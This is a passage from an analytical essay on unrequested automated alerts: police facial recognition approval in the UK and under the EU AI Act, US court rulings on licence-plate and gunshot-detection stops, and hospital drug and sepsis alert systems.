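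The condition that wanted people "could be" in the area may also be easy to meet. If a force has a list of several thousand Londoners, at least one of them could be on almost any busy street in London. The condition would be stricter if officers had to give evidence about particular people, as they already do when they rely on specific intelligence. TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws* reports that Sarah Jones, the policing minister, told the BBC she would not expect police to use the technology to find someone with an unpaid parking fine. Excluding such people would limit the watchlist, which is probably where a limit would have the most effect.

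William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, replied on 17 November in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He supports the plan for a single oversight body with compliance powers but complains that the consultation response lacks detail. He asks which safeguards will be in the act and which only in the code of practice, how officials will measure necessity and proportionality, who will decide whether a particular technology is effective and acceptable, and whether the new body will have enough money.

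Webster's question about the act and the code affects authorization because Parliament would have to pass another act to change an approval rule in the statute, whereas ministers can usually revise a code more easily. He has also watched recent deployments and found that practices differ between forces, so a superintendent's approval may involve more scrutiny in some forces than in others. These differences could last for some time, since the Home Office expected when the consultation opened that any new law would take about two years to get through Parliament, according to Computer Weekly.

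### Should someone outside the police approve deployments?

Liberty, the human rights group that represented Bridges, thinks a superintendent is too close to the operation and wants an independent body to authorize every live deployment. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, asks for independent approval of the highest-risk deployments, including live biometrics.

Academics who answered the consultation suggested ways to divide responsibility for approval. Oswald, McCartney and colleagues (2026), in *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement*, proposed that an independent regulator approve high-risk uses in advance. Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, proposed that the police continue to approve ordinary deployments themselves, and would add an independent decision for specified ones.

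British law already uses both models for secret surveillance. A superintendent can authorize officers to follow someone covertly in public. To put a listening device in that person's home, officers need a chief constable's agreement and normally the approval of a judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge. The government could argue that scanning a street openly, with signs, is closer to following someone in public. Liberty's side can reply that officers have a reason to watch a suspect they follow, but the police have no reason to examine almost everyone who passes a live camera.

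A small outside panel could handle applications for individual deployments, since 200 a year is about four a week. Nobody could review 3 million comparisons, and even the 2,100 alerts came too quickly for an outside decision on each. The number of deployments will grow, because the Home Office is paying to triple the number of vans with live cameras, and an approver who sees many similar applications may start to approve them by habit.

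Independent approval might not have changed much in the cases that reached court. An outside approver applying the Metropolitan Police's policy would probably have accepted most hotspot deployments, because the policy permits them. Independent approval is likely to matter more if the law also narrows the purposes for which police can scan, and Liberty asks for both changes.

### What "each use" means in the EU's AI Act

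The European Union requires someone outside the police to approve live scanning. Article 5 of its 2024 AI Act forbids police to identify people remotely and in real time in public places, except where strictly necessary for one of three purposes. The first is to find particular missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second is to prevent an imminent threat to life or a real threat of a terrorist attack. The third is to find a suspect in a serious crime that the act lists and that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. These exceptions apply only in countries that have passed their own law permitting such uses.

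The act requires prior authorization for "each use". A separate rule, Article 26(10), covers searches that police make later, such as running recorded video through the software. Both provisions forbid decisions that harm a person legally and are based solely on the system's output.

| | Live identification, Article 5 | Later identification, Article 26(10) |
|---|---|---|
| What needs approval | Each use in a public place for law enforcement | Use in an investigation to search for a particular suspect or convicted person |
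| Who approves | A court or an independent administrative authority | A court or an administrative authority whose decision a court can review |
| When police must ask | Before they start | Before they start, or without undue delay and within 48 hours |
| In an urgent case | Police may start, but must ask within 24 hours | No separate urgent procedure |
| Main exception | None for a first identification | No approval needed to identify a potential suspect for the first time from verifiable facts linked to the crime |
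| If the answer is no | Stop at once and delete all data and results | Stop at once and delete the personal data linked to the use |
| Does it apply today? | Yes, since 2 February 2025 | Not yet, under the postponed timetable |

The act's rules for high-risk systems, including Article 26(10), were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed to delay them until 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind.

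The act sets deadlines for the police to request authorization, but none for the court to answer. In an emergency, officers could therefore scan a station for nearly a day before the court received a request, and continue while it considered one. If the court refused, they would have to delete the results, but they might already have stopped someone based on a match.

The exception for a first identification covers one of the most common requests. A detective with a shop camera's picture of an unknown shoplifter could search for a name without asking a judge, but would need approval to go on using the system to trace that person through other recordings. By contrast, New Orleans's rules required a supervisor's approval for that first search.

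"Each use" in Article 5 could in theory mean each comparison, match or operation, but the rest of the article makes sense only if it means each operation. The court must limit the period, the area and the people whom the police are looking for, and a match has no period or area to limit. The police must ask before the use begins, but nobody can describe a match before it happens. The act's rule against relying solely on the output of a use also treats a match as an output rather than a use.

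An operation in this sense is still much narrower than a British deployment. Article 5 lets police use the system only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual". A judge could approve a search for one murder suspect at two stations over a weekend, and perhaps for three suspects in the same case. The same judge probably could not approve a hotspot deployment with thousands of people on the list, many of them wanted for crimes not serious enough to qualify. The EU's version keeps most of what a warrant requires, because somebody must give a reason for looking for a particular person in a particular place before the scanning starts, though not for scanning each passer-by.

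The act does not set a maximum length for a use, however. If a court allowed a search to run for six months across a city's cameras, it would still be one use with one authorization. The court is supposed to allow only what is strictly necessary, so the length and scope of a search will depend largely on how strict national judges are.

British campaigners disagree about whether to copy this law. Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) favours the European model and calls its short list of serious purposes a sensible compromise if the government insists on continuing with the technology. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* warns against it, arguing that the safeguards are vague and police can get around them in many situations. The gap between the two provisions gives this warning some support, because police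 who record a street and search the video later face lighter rules than police who search it live. The act counts short delays as real-time use so that police cannot avoid Article 5 by waiting a few minutes, but it does not say how long a short delay can be. Article 26(10) still forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person.

### Matching without alerts in Edmonton

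In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial that equipped up to 50 officers with facial recognition body cameras from Axon, an American police equipment supplier. The software was set to recognize about 7,000 people. Police had marked most of them as a possible danger to officers, for example because they had been violent or carried weapons, and about 700 had warrants for serious crimes.

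The police authorized the software to scan and match faces but not to alert the officers wearing the cameras. It compared the faces of people the officers dealt with against the list, and trained staff reviewed the matches later to see how well the software had worked. An officer could therefore stand in front of a person the system had identified as dangerous without knowing it.

This arrangement removes the risk that a false match will lead to a wrongful stop, as happened to Thompson. It also lets a force estimate how many alerts would be false before deciding whether officers should receive any. The estimate is imperfect because staff comparing pictures at a desk cannot ask the person's name. If they disagree with the software about a close resemblance, they may never learn which was right.

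People who object to the scanning itself gain much less from a trial without alerts. The cameras still captured bystanders, and the software still examined faces without anyone asking about a particular one. Diane McLeod, Alberta's privacy commissioner, received the police's privacy assessment on the day they announced the trial, so the scanning began before she could finish reviewing it. The police apparently thought they could start such a trial on their own authority.

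How the EU's act would classify such a trial depends on when the software compares the faces. If it ran only after the officers' shifts, it would probably count as later identification, which has lighter rules. But if it matched the faces at once and hid the results, the comparison would be live even though the officers learned of it later. The act's definition of real-time use refers to capturing, comparing and identifying without a significant delay, and does not mention telling anyone. A force that withheld the alerts could therefore still need a judge's approval for the scanning, and it would need to decide separately who could later turn the alerts on.

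## Can an alert that nobody asked for justify a police stop?

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment governs how an officer on the street may respond to an alert, even if no rule governed the alert itself. Police need reasonable suspicion to stop someone briefly and probable cause to arrest them. The officer can decide to make a stop without anyone else's approval, and a judge may examine that decision months or years later.

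Reasonable suspicion means that an officer can point to specific facts that would make an objective observer suspect the particular person stopped. A hunch is not enough, but Justice Dougherty (2026), in *Commonwealth v. Foster*, quotes the US Supreme Court's view that the standard "falls considerably short" of 51% accuracy. Probable cause requires more. An arrest requires facts that would lead a reasonably cautious person to believe that the suspect has committed a crime, and a search requires a fair probability that police will find evidence.

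Judges weigh all the circumstances together, and the suspicion has to attach to the person police stop. Alerts differ greatly in how well they connect suspicion to that person. Many alerts would pass if the test were only a percentage. In the earlier example of a street camera with ten listed people in the crowd, nearly half the alerts were correct.

| Alert | What the software detects | Connection to the person stopped | What an officer can check first |
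|---|---|---|---|
| Licence plate | A number on a list | Driving the listed car | The number on the car and the entry on the list |
| Gunshot | A sound and its approximate source | Being nearby | Other reports, and what is happening at the scene |
| Suspicious movement | A pattern associated with crime | Having moved in that way | Whether the movement happened, but not easily what it means |

### A misread licence plate

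Plate readers photograph passing cars and compare the plate numbers with a list of stolen or wanted vehicles. On a March night in 2009, a reader on a San Francisco police car misread one digit of the plate on Denise Green's burgundy Lexus, and the resulting number was on the list. The photograph was too blurry for the officers in the car to check. They already had a suspect in custody, so they radioed the number to a dispatcher, who confirmed that it was wanted but said it belonged to a grey GMC truck.

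Sergeant Ja Han Kim heard the exchange and saw that the first part of Green's plate matched. He followed her and waited behind her at a red light but did not read the rest of the plate. After backup arrived, he pulled her over. At least four officers pointed guns at her, and Kim handcuffed her on her knees. Officers searched Green and her car before Kim checked her full plate number. Green estimated that the stop lasted 18 to 20 minutes.

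San Francisco trained its officers to check an alert in two ways, by reading the plate themselves and by confirming that the number was still wanted. The dispatcher made only the second check, using the software's incorrect number. A database check can catch an outdated entry, but someone has to look at the car to catch a misread plate.

Judge Sessions (2014), in *Green v. City and County of San Francisco*, wrote that an unconfirmed alert from a license plate reader does not by itself create reasonable suspicion. The city had not disputed this, so the federal appeals court did not have to consider how accurate a plate reader would need to be. The court did not rule that the stop was unlawful. It sent the case back because a jury could reasonably find that the officer, Kim, lacked reasonable suspicion, in effect arrested Green without probable cause, or used excessive force.

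The city argued that Kim could assume the first officers had read the plate. Police can normally rely on what their colleagues tell them, but nobody had told Kim that the plate had been read, and the department had no rule about which officer should check. It is clear who approved a written request, but when an alert passes between officers by radio, each may think another has already verified it.

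Even a correct reading identifies only the car. This matters little if the car is stolen, but more if police are looking for its owner. In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), the Supreme Court allowed an officer to infer that the owner was driving when nothing suggested otherwise.

### A gunshot and the people nearby

ShotSpotter uses microphones to detect and locate sounds that resemble gunfire. A company employee listens to each recording before police receive an alert. The alert gives an approximate address but does not identify a suspect.

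Early one morning in July 2018, Officer Travis Ellefritz responded to two ShotSpotter alerts on a street in Peoria, Illinois. A dispatcher told him on the way that cars were leaving and a man was running away. About five and a half minutes after the first alert, he stopped the only car he saw on the street. Its occupants pointed back towards a crowd and shouted, "They are down there!" Ellefritz found a handgun under the seat of Terrill Rickmon, a passenger with a gunshot wound in his leg. Rickmon's criminal record barred him from having a gun.

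The federal appeals court upheld the stop. In *United States v. Rickmon*, Judge Flaum (2020) compared the alerts to an anonymous tip and doubted that a single alert would be enough. But 911 callers had confirmed the shooting, the danger was serious, the road was otherwise empty, and Ellefritz knew of earlier shootings there. The court did not decide how reliable ShotSpotter is. Chief Judge Diane Wood dissented because she thought the facts did not support reasonable suspicion, according to Rickmon's law firm, Quarles & Brady.

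Police may not often have a 911 call to confirm an alert. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) cites a study of St. Louis by Mares and Blackburn, in which 911 calls about gunfire fell by about 30% after the city installed the sensors. If residents call less because they expect the sensors to alert police, the system reduces the kind of independent evidence that made the stop in *Rickmon* lawful. But requiring a call would mean ignoring a lot of gunfire. Another study that the Inspector General cites found that residents of Washington, DC, reported only 12.4% of shootings to 911.

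In *Foster*, decided in May 2026, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court upheld a stop without citing any 911 call. At about 2 a.m. one night in 2019, two alerts reported five shots near a house in Pittsburgh. Officer Nathan Powers arrived 10 to 15 seconds after the second alert and saw Jamar Foster and Tiffany Towns in a parked car. Nobody else was on the street. Foster got out and walked towards a house while Towns reached for things in the car. Powers ordered Foster to come back.

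Five of the seven justices found that the alerts, the officer's quick arrival, the empty street and the pair's behaviour together created reasonable suspicion. They accepted that none of these facts might be enough alone. They declined Foster's request to treat the alerts as anonymous tips, which would have needed confirmation. They relied partly on *District of Columbia v. R.W.* (2026) to count Towns's movements against Foster. In that case, the US Supreme Court held that passengers' flight from a car could make its driver look suspicious.

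Justice Donohue (2026), in *Commonwealth v. Foster*, objected that Foster had done nothing unusual for someone who had just parked outside a house. ShotSpotter takes 30 to 45 seconds to send an alert, and at least 40 seconds had passed since the last shots. In that time the shooter could have left, or Foster could have arrived. The reported address was accurate only to within 80 to 100 feet, and the neighbourhood was densely populated. Apart from the pair's behaviour, the main evidence against Foster was that he was near that address, and Donohue would have held this insufficient.

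Donohue's objection is persuasive because the alert affected how the officer saw the behaviour. A man walking from his car to a house at 2 a.m. looks suspicious mainly to an officer who has just heard about gunfire. Courts ask for facts that support an alert, but the alert itself may lead an officer to see ordinary facts as suspicious.

The alerts were apparently correct. According to the criminal complaint, which the court could not consider, Towns told police that she had fired her gun by accident. Foster was convicted of drunk driving and driving without a valid licence. An accurate gunshot alert can therefore lead police to stop someone who did not fire the gun and charge them with something else.

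Gunshot alerts may also reduce how much other evidence police need for a stop. In a 2022 case, three justices of Wisconsin's Supreme Court argued that less suspicion is required when the suspected crime is more serious, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW addresses use of ShotSpotter alert in assessing reasonableness of Terry stop* (2022). On that view, an alert gives an officer a reason to suspect somebody and also makes weaker evidence acceptable. If the sound was actually a firework, there was no shooting to justify either the suspicion or the lower standard.

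### What police found after alerts in Chicago

The Chicago Office of Inspector General examined 50,176 ShotSpotter alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them, which is 9.1% of all the alerts, or 10.9% of those with a recorded outcome. In their reports, officers linked 1,056 alerts to stops of 1,740 people. They patted somebody down after 825 of those alerts, but recovered a gun after only 152, or about 14% of the 1,056.

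*Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood*, a reply by ShotSpotter's maker, SoundThinking, argues that an alert can be correct even if police find nothing, because the shooter may have left or picked up the shell casings. The company puts its false positive rate at 0.5% across all its customers over four years. However, the Pulitzer Center reports that the company commissioned the audit behind its separate claim of 97% accuracy, and that the audit relied on customers' feedback. Police who find no evidence usually cannot tell whether they missed a shooter or responded to a firework, so they may not report a mistake. If the 0.5% figure also relies on customers' feedback, it counts only the errors that somebody noticed, while the Inspector General's figure counts mostly the gunfire that left evidence. The true error rate probably lies between the two.

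Neither figure measures how often the people stopped had anything to do with a shooting. Police recovered guns after 14% of alerts with a recorded stop, which comes closer, though some of those guns may have been unrelated to the shooting, and some shooters may have thrown theirs away. SoundThinking has a better case for sending officers to the scene. It calculates that its alerts led Chicago police to over 800 more gunshot victims than 911 calls did. Officers can look for a victim without suspecting anyone, so this benefit does not depend on stopping people there.

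Some Chicago officers also used past alerts to justify stops when they were not responding to a new one. The Inspector General's office sampled 72 stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter but did not include an alert's event number. In ten of them, officers cited the frequency of alerts in the area as a reason for the stop or for what they did during it. Only one of those ten stops led to an arrest. An alert can add to suspicion of people who live nearby long after anyone could check whether it was correct.

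Pennsylvania's court made such reasoning harder in one respect when it held in *Commonwealth v. Lewis* (2025) that police must prove an area has a high crime rate, not merely assert it. In *Commonwealth v. Foster*, it rejected Powers's vague testimony about a past "hot spot". But police might now offer the number of ShotSpotter alerts as proof, and any false alerts would then become evidence in later cases. Justice Wecht (2026), in *Foster*, would avoid this by barring courts from considering a neighbourhood's crime rate at all.

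### Software that flags suspicious movement

A supervisor can inspect a plate reader's list and remove a car that should not be on it, but software that flags suspicious movement has no such list because it selects people by how they travel. In 2025, Stanley of the ACLU criticized Flock, a large maker of plate readers, for using AI to alert police to drivers whose movements looked suspicious. That November, the Associated Press reported that an algorithm used by the US Border Patrol flagged cars based on their origin, destination and route. Local police then often stopped the drivers for minor offences, such as speeding or having an air freshener that blocked the view.

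Police can largely avoid the reasonable suspicion test by stopping a driver flagged by an alert for a traffic offence instead. Under *Whren v. United States* (1996), an officer who sees a traffic offence can stop the driver whatever the officer's real motive. The prosecution can then defend the stop without mentioning the alert, and the driver may never learn of the alert.

Police increasingly have the data for more elaborate alerts. Hundreds of American departments run real-time crime centres, where staff monitor data from across a city. NPR's *Flock is catching flak* (2026) describes Fusus, software from the police equipment company Axon that combines data from plate readers, body cameras, gunshot detectors, 911 dispatch and surveillance cameras, including those of businesses that opt in. Just over 100 agencies used Fusus in 2024, and Axon reports that the number has more than doubled since.

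The officers NPR interviewed valued Fusus mainly because it helped them answer questions quickly. A sheriff's office in South Carolina, for example, combined city footage with licence plate data to find a man who had shot an officer. That is closer to a query than to an alert, since the police were investigating a known crime. A crime centre could also make alerts safer, because staff who receive a gunshot alert could check a nearby camera before an officer stops anyone. But it also makes it easy to combine several weak signs about one person and treat them as strong evidence.

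In *Machine Learning, Automated Suspicion Algorithms, and the Fourth Amendment*, legal scholar Michael Rich (2016) divides the decision about whether police have grounds to suspect someone into two steps, establishing the facts and deciding whether those facts point to a crime. Plate readers and gunshot detectors help with the first step. Programs that identify people likely to be committing crimes, which Rich calls "automated suspicion algorithms", also take on the second, which only people used to perform.

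Suppose software flags a car that has driven from a border town to the same motel three times in a month. An officer can confirm the trips, but the idea that they indicate smuggling comes from patterns in other people's data. The officer may see a nurse's uniform on the back seat and realize that the driver could be working nearby. Reasonable suspicion depends on everything the officer knows, including the uniform, which the software has no record of.

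Rich argues that if such a prediction cannot justify a stop by itself, courts must consider it along with the other circumstances. This seems sensible, but it can lead courts to count the same fact twice. If the software flagged the car partly because it was out late in a high-crime area, the officer should not be able to cite the hour and the area as further reasons. A judge can prevent this double counting only by finding out which data the software used.

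Others disagree about whether these predictions would improve policing. Simmons (2016), in *Quantifying Criminal Procedure*, argues that algorithms could judge suspicion much more accurately than officers do, so that police stop fewer innocent people, provided that neither the software nor its data rely on improper factors such as race. *Reasonably Suspicious Algorithms*, an article on border policing, warns that people will mistake flawed predictions for neutral ones, which would weaken the reasonable suspicion standard. Simmons is right that algorithms should be compared with officers, whose own hunches can be wrong or biased. But that comparison requires records of every flagged driver, including those whom police stopped for speeding and found innocent.

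### Judging a machine like a drug dog

American courts already have a method for judging alerts from a source that cannot explain them. In 2006 a police dog named Aldo signalled that he smelled drugs on Clayton Harris's truck in Florida. Police searched the truck and found none of the drugs Aldo could detect, but they did find ingredients for methamphetamine. At a later stop, Aldo alerted to the truck again, and police found nothing of interest. Florida's Supreme Court held that police needed records of the dog's performance in the field, including his false alerts, to establish probable cause.

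The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Florida v. Harris* (2013). According to the opinion, published by FindLaw, field records can understate or overstate a dog's errors. If a dog misses drugs, police usually don't search and never discover the error. If a dog alerts and police find nothing, the dog may have smelled drugs that were there earlier. In a controlled test, the organizers know where the drugs are, so a court can presume that a certified dog's alert provides probable cause. The defendant can still challenge the test or the particular alert.

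SoundThinking's reply to the Chicago figures relies on similar reasoning, and the company is right that an empty street does not prove an alert was false. But a test does not measure how often alerts are correct in ordinary use. Suppose a detector finds 95% of targets and wrongly flags 5% of everything else. If half the cars in a test contain drugs, 95% of its alerts are correct. On a road where one car in a hundred contains drugs, the share falls to about 16%. The rarity of the target matters more for plate readers and microphones, because they monitor everyone in range, while police often use a dog on a car they have already stopped.

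Machines can also have much better field records than Aldo, whose handler recorded only the alerts that led to arrests. A plate reader can log every alert, and an officer can easily note whether the plate number was right. The Innocence Project (2025), in a brief supporting Foster, argued that ShotSpotter could not be considered reliable enough to support suspicion without proper empirical testing. Pennsylvania's court did not settle this. At the original hearing, Powers described how precisely the system locates a sound, but nobody presented evidence on how reliably it distinguishes gunshots from other noises.

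Controlled tests could work well for two of the three kinds of alert. Testers can drive known plates past a camera or fire a gun at a known place. They cannot test alerts for "suspicious" movement this way, because there is no correct answer to check them against. They could ask experienced officers which journeys look suspicious, but the test would then measure whether the software agrees with officers, not whether it finds criminals.

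### What a check before the stop can replace

Checking an alert before a stop can prevent serious harm with little effort. Kim admitted that reading Green's whole plate would have removed his grounds for stopping her, and he had time to do it at the red light. Officers must also have their reason for a stop before they act, which preserves one benefit of authorization before a search. In *Rickmon*, the court refused to count a 911 call that the dispatcher had not passed on to Ellefritz, even though it would have supported the stop.

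But the officer does not have to write the reason down beforehand, and a court can accept a reason the officer did not have in mind. Donohue points out that a prosecutor, not Powers, first suggested that Towns was hiding something. Dougherty answers that an officer's thoughts are irrelevant if the facts objectively justify the stop. Lawyers can therefore assemble a justification afterwards from details that played little part in the decision. A written request would take too long on the street, but an officer could say over the radio, "I have read the plate and it matches." In Green's case, that would have shown who was responsible for the check and probably exposed the mistake.

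Courts also review relatively few of these stops. Rickmon and Foster could challenge theirs because police had found evidence and prosecutors had charged them. A person released without charge has to sue, as Green did, and five years after the stop her appeal won her only the chance of a trial. In Chicago, officers recorded an arrest after 244 of the 1,056 alerts linked to stops. Most of the stops linked to the other alerts probably never came before a judge.

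Even a perfect check before every stop would not undo the monitoring that came before it. If Kim had read Green's plate, Green could have driven home, but the camera would still have scanned her plate and those of the drivers around her. An officer at the roadside also cannot easily tell whether a car belongs on the list, because querying the database again only confirms that somebody put it there.

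## What have hospitals learned from alerts that clinicians did not request?

Hospitals have sent clinicians unrequested alerts for decades, and researchers have tested many of these systems in randomized trials. As with police alerts, a person must still decide how to respond.

### From reference tools to alerts in the patient record

Physicians look up whether two drugs are safe together in a handbook or database only when they suspect a problem. Once physicians began entering their orders on computers, software could check each new drug against the patient's allergies, test results and other medicines without being asked. It could also monitor blood pressure and laboratory results for signs that a patient was getting worse.

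Hospitals call these alerts clinical decision support. In *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems*, Kawamoto, Houlihan and Balas (2005) defined it as any computer or paper system that uses a patient's characteristics to give a clinician an assessment or recommendation. They reviewed 70 randomized trials with about 6,000 clinicians and 130,000 patients, and found that decision support significantly improved clinical practice in 68% of the trials.

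Systems that advise clinicians succeeded 75% of the time when they delivered the advice automatically, and never when clinicians had to consult them. Three other features predicted success: using a computer, giving the advice when and where the clinician made the decision, and recommending an action instead of only describing the patient's condition. Of the 32 systems that had all four features, 30 improved practice.

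This is the best evidence for push-driven systems, and it fits what happened in the Nairobi clinics where clinicians clicked for feedback in only about 60% of visits. But the review mostly compared different systems in different hospitals, so automatic delivery may not explain the whole gap. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 37 to 84 points rather than exactly 75, though even 37 would be large. The review also counted a system as successful if it changed what clinicians did, which does not always make patients healthier. And the trials date from 2003 or earlier, when clinicians probably had fewer alerts competing for their attention.

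A more recent randomized trial, *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), did measure deaths. Its software read recordings of the heart's electrical activity and warned physicians about hospital patients at high risk of dying. In the trial of 39 physicians and 15,965 patients, the alerts reduced deaths from any cause, which was the primary outcome.

### Why clinicians override most drug alerts

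*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of drug alerts and found average override rates between 46% and 96%. In most of the studies, physicians, pharmacists or nurses later checked patients' records against guidelines to judge whether the prescriber had been right to override the alert.

| What the alert warns about | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
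|---|---:|---:|
| An allergy to the drug | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| An interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| The dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Risks for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Poor kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |

The review's text gives 27% as the lowest figure for appropriate kidney overrides, but one of the studies it lists found 12%. In that study, prescribers overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of kidney alerts. The study's reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides. If those shares held for all overrides, every 100 allergy alerts led to about six inappropriate overrides, and every 100 kidney alerts led to about 69. A hospital that looked only at override rates would have concluded that the two kinds of alert were equally unhelpful.

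Clinicians are right to ignore many alerts. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, researchers checked 382 medication alerts against patients' records and found that only 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant. They had picked drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode, so the relevant share across all alerts may be higher.

Clinicians still override many warnings after the least important ones are removed. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug interaction alerts at primary care practices that had already screened out many minor ones, and found that prescribers overrode 60% of the rest. The researchers then checked 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode most often. They judged 68% appropriate, but many of the others exposed patients to dangers such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

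Repetition seems to be a large part of the problem of alert fatigue. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. Each year, a typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders about recommended care and about 1,000 drug alerts. About a quarter of the reminders repeated one that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Clinicians typically accepted about 19% of reminders and almost no drug alerts.

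In one study, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. For example, a clinician who received three reminders per visit and accepted 20% of them would accept 0.6 per visit. With a fourth, the acceptance rate would fall to 14%, or 0.56 per visit, so the extra reminder would not increase the number accepted. This assumes that the extra reminders caused the drop, but the study compared clinicians who may have differed in other ways. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats.

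Ancker and colleagues found no evidence that clinicians grew tired of a new reminder just because it had been in use for months, though they could test this on only six reminders. However, they cite a study in which the response rate to a clinical trial recruitment alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. In their own study, seeing more patients did not make clinicians less likely to accept alerts. If repetition matters more than an alert's age or a clinician's workload, a hospital could reduce alert fatigue by suppressing repeats while keeping the first warning.

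Alerts can also come at the wrong moment. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a patient's chart with "a very specific goal" and having no interest in a prompt to update the patient's resuscitation status. The same clinician complained of needing six clicks to find one answer when no alert supplied it, which suggests that clinicians may want fewer interruptions and still dislike having to search.

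Most drug alerts interrupt a clinician who has already decided on an order, so a prescriber who overrides one is going ahead with a decision they had thought about before seeing the alert. A sepsis alert can arrive when nobody has considered treating the patient for sepsis, so the clinician has no earlier decision to compare it with.

### Two early sepsis systems

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Hospitals want early warnings because delay is dangerous. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. But only a few patients in a hundred develop sepsis, so many alerts are likely to be false.

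Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays. A later review, *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, reports that the model detected 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 1,709 who had sepsis.

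Roughly 6,900 hospital stays set off an alert, and only about 840 of them involved sepsis. Clinicians gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the patients the model missed, so they often recognized sepsis without an alert. Their workload would have been much heavier if they had responded every time a patient's score passed the threshold, because they would have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one who developed sepsis in the next four hours.

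Epic disputed the results. One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, objected that the company's own analysis defined sepsis by billing codes, though the researcher did not think the analysis was wrong. Billing codes can show that a patient had sepsis at some point, but they are a poor guide to when it began, which matters in judging whether a warning came early enough to be useful.

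The model also appears to have relied partly on what clinicians had already noticed. Its inputs included antibiotic orders, which physicians often write because they suspect an infection. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, the model's reported accuracy was 87% over the whole hospital stay, 63% before clinicians suspected sepsis and 53% before they ordered a blood culture. Even an accurate warning adds little once the physician has ordered antibiotics. At one hospital system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

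Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the other system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), with advice from nurses and intensive care physicians. At one hospital it replaced a simpler pop-up that, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, appeared whenever a patient met a fixed set of criteria. TREWS prompted a clinician to evaluate each alert and confirm whether sepsis was likely.

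In 2022 Roy Adams and colleagues published a study of TREWS, which had monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. They analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics, and compared those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with the rest. After adjusting for differences between the patients, they found that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower with prompt confirmation, a relative reduction of 18.7%. Those figures imply mortality of about 14% with prompt confirmation and 18% without it.

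| | Epic's first model | TREWS |
|---|---|---|
| Main study | Wong and colleagues, 2021 | Adams and colleagues, 2022 |
| Patients analysed | 38,455 hospital stays, with and without sepsis | 6,877 patients with sepsis, all flagged by the system |
| Question | How often was the model right? | Did patients do better if a clinician confirmed the alert promptly? |
| Main result | Detected 33% of cases; 12% of flagged patients had sepsis | Mortality 3.3 points lower with prompt confirmation |
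| Comparison missing | Deaths with and without alerts | Deaths with and without alerts |

Neither study compared patients who had alerts with similar patients who had none, so the two studies don't establish that TREWS saved lives and Epic's model did not. The TREWS study did not randomize which alerts clinicians confirmed quickly. Clinicians may have confirmed the clearest cases first, and obvious sepsis is easier to treat correctly. Prompt confirmation may also have been more common on wards with enough staff, where patients would have received better care anyway. Adams and colleagues adjusted for differences in the data they had, but hospital records rarely include everything a nurse notices at the bedside.

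Even if prompt confirmation did save lives, the clinicians who responded would deserve part of the credit. A hospital that installed the same software without enough people to evaluate its alerts might benefit very little.

### What newer trials and models show

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust using their own patients' data. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, although more than 100 healthcare organizations still had the original. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. The new version produced the alerts while the old one ran silently.

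The new version was clearly better. With the threshold at each site set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. The new version's correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, such as ordering antibiotics.

But most alerts were still false, and the number that clinicians face depends on how a hospital uses the scores. The model rescores every patient every 15 minutes, so the same patient can set off many alerts.

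| Period in which sepsis must develop for an alert to count as correct | Alerts per correct alert |
|---|---:|
| Next 4 hours | 24–69 |
| Next 12 hours | 21–35 |
| Rest of the hospital stay | 4–8 |

A hospital can suppress further alerts about a patient for eight hours after the first. Wong and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the number of alerts but did not make the remaining ones much more accurate. Clinicians may also get no new warning if the patient deteriorates in the seventh hour, so whoever sets the silent period is deciding that fewer interruptions are worth that risk.

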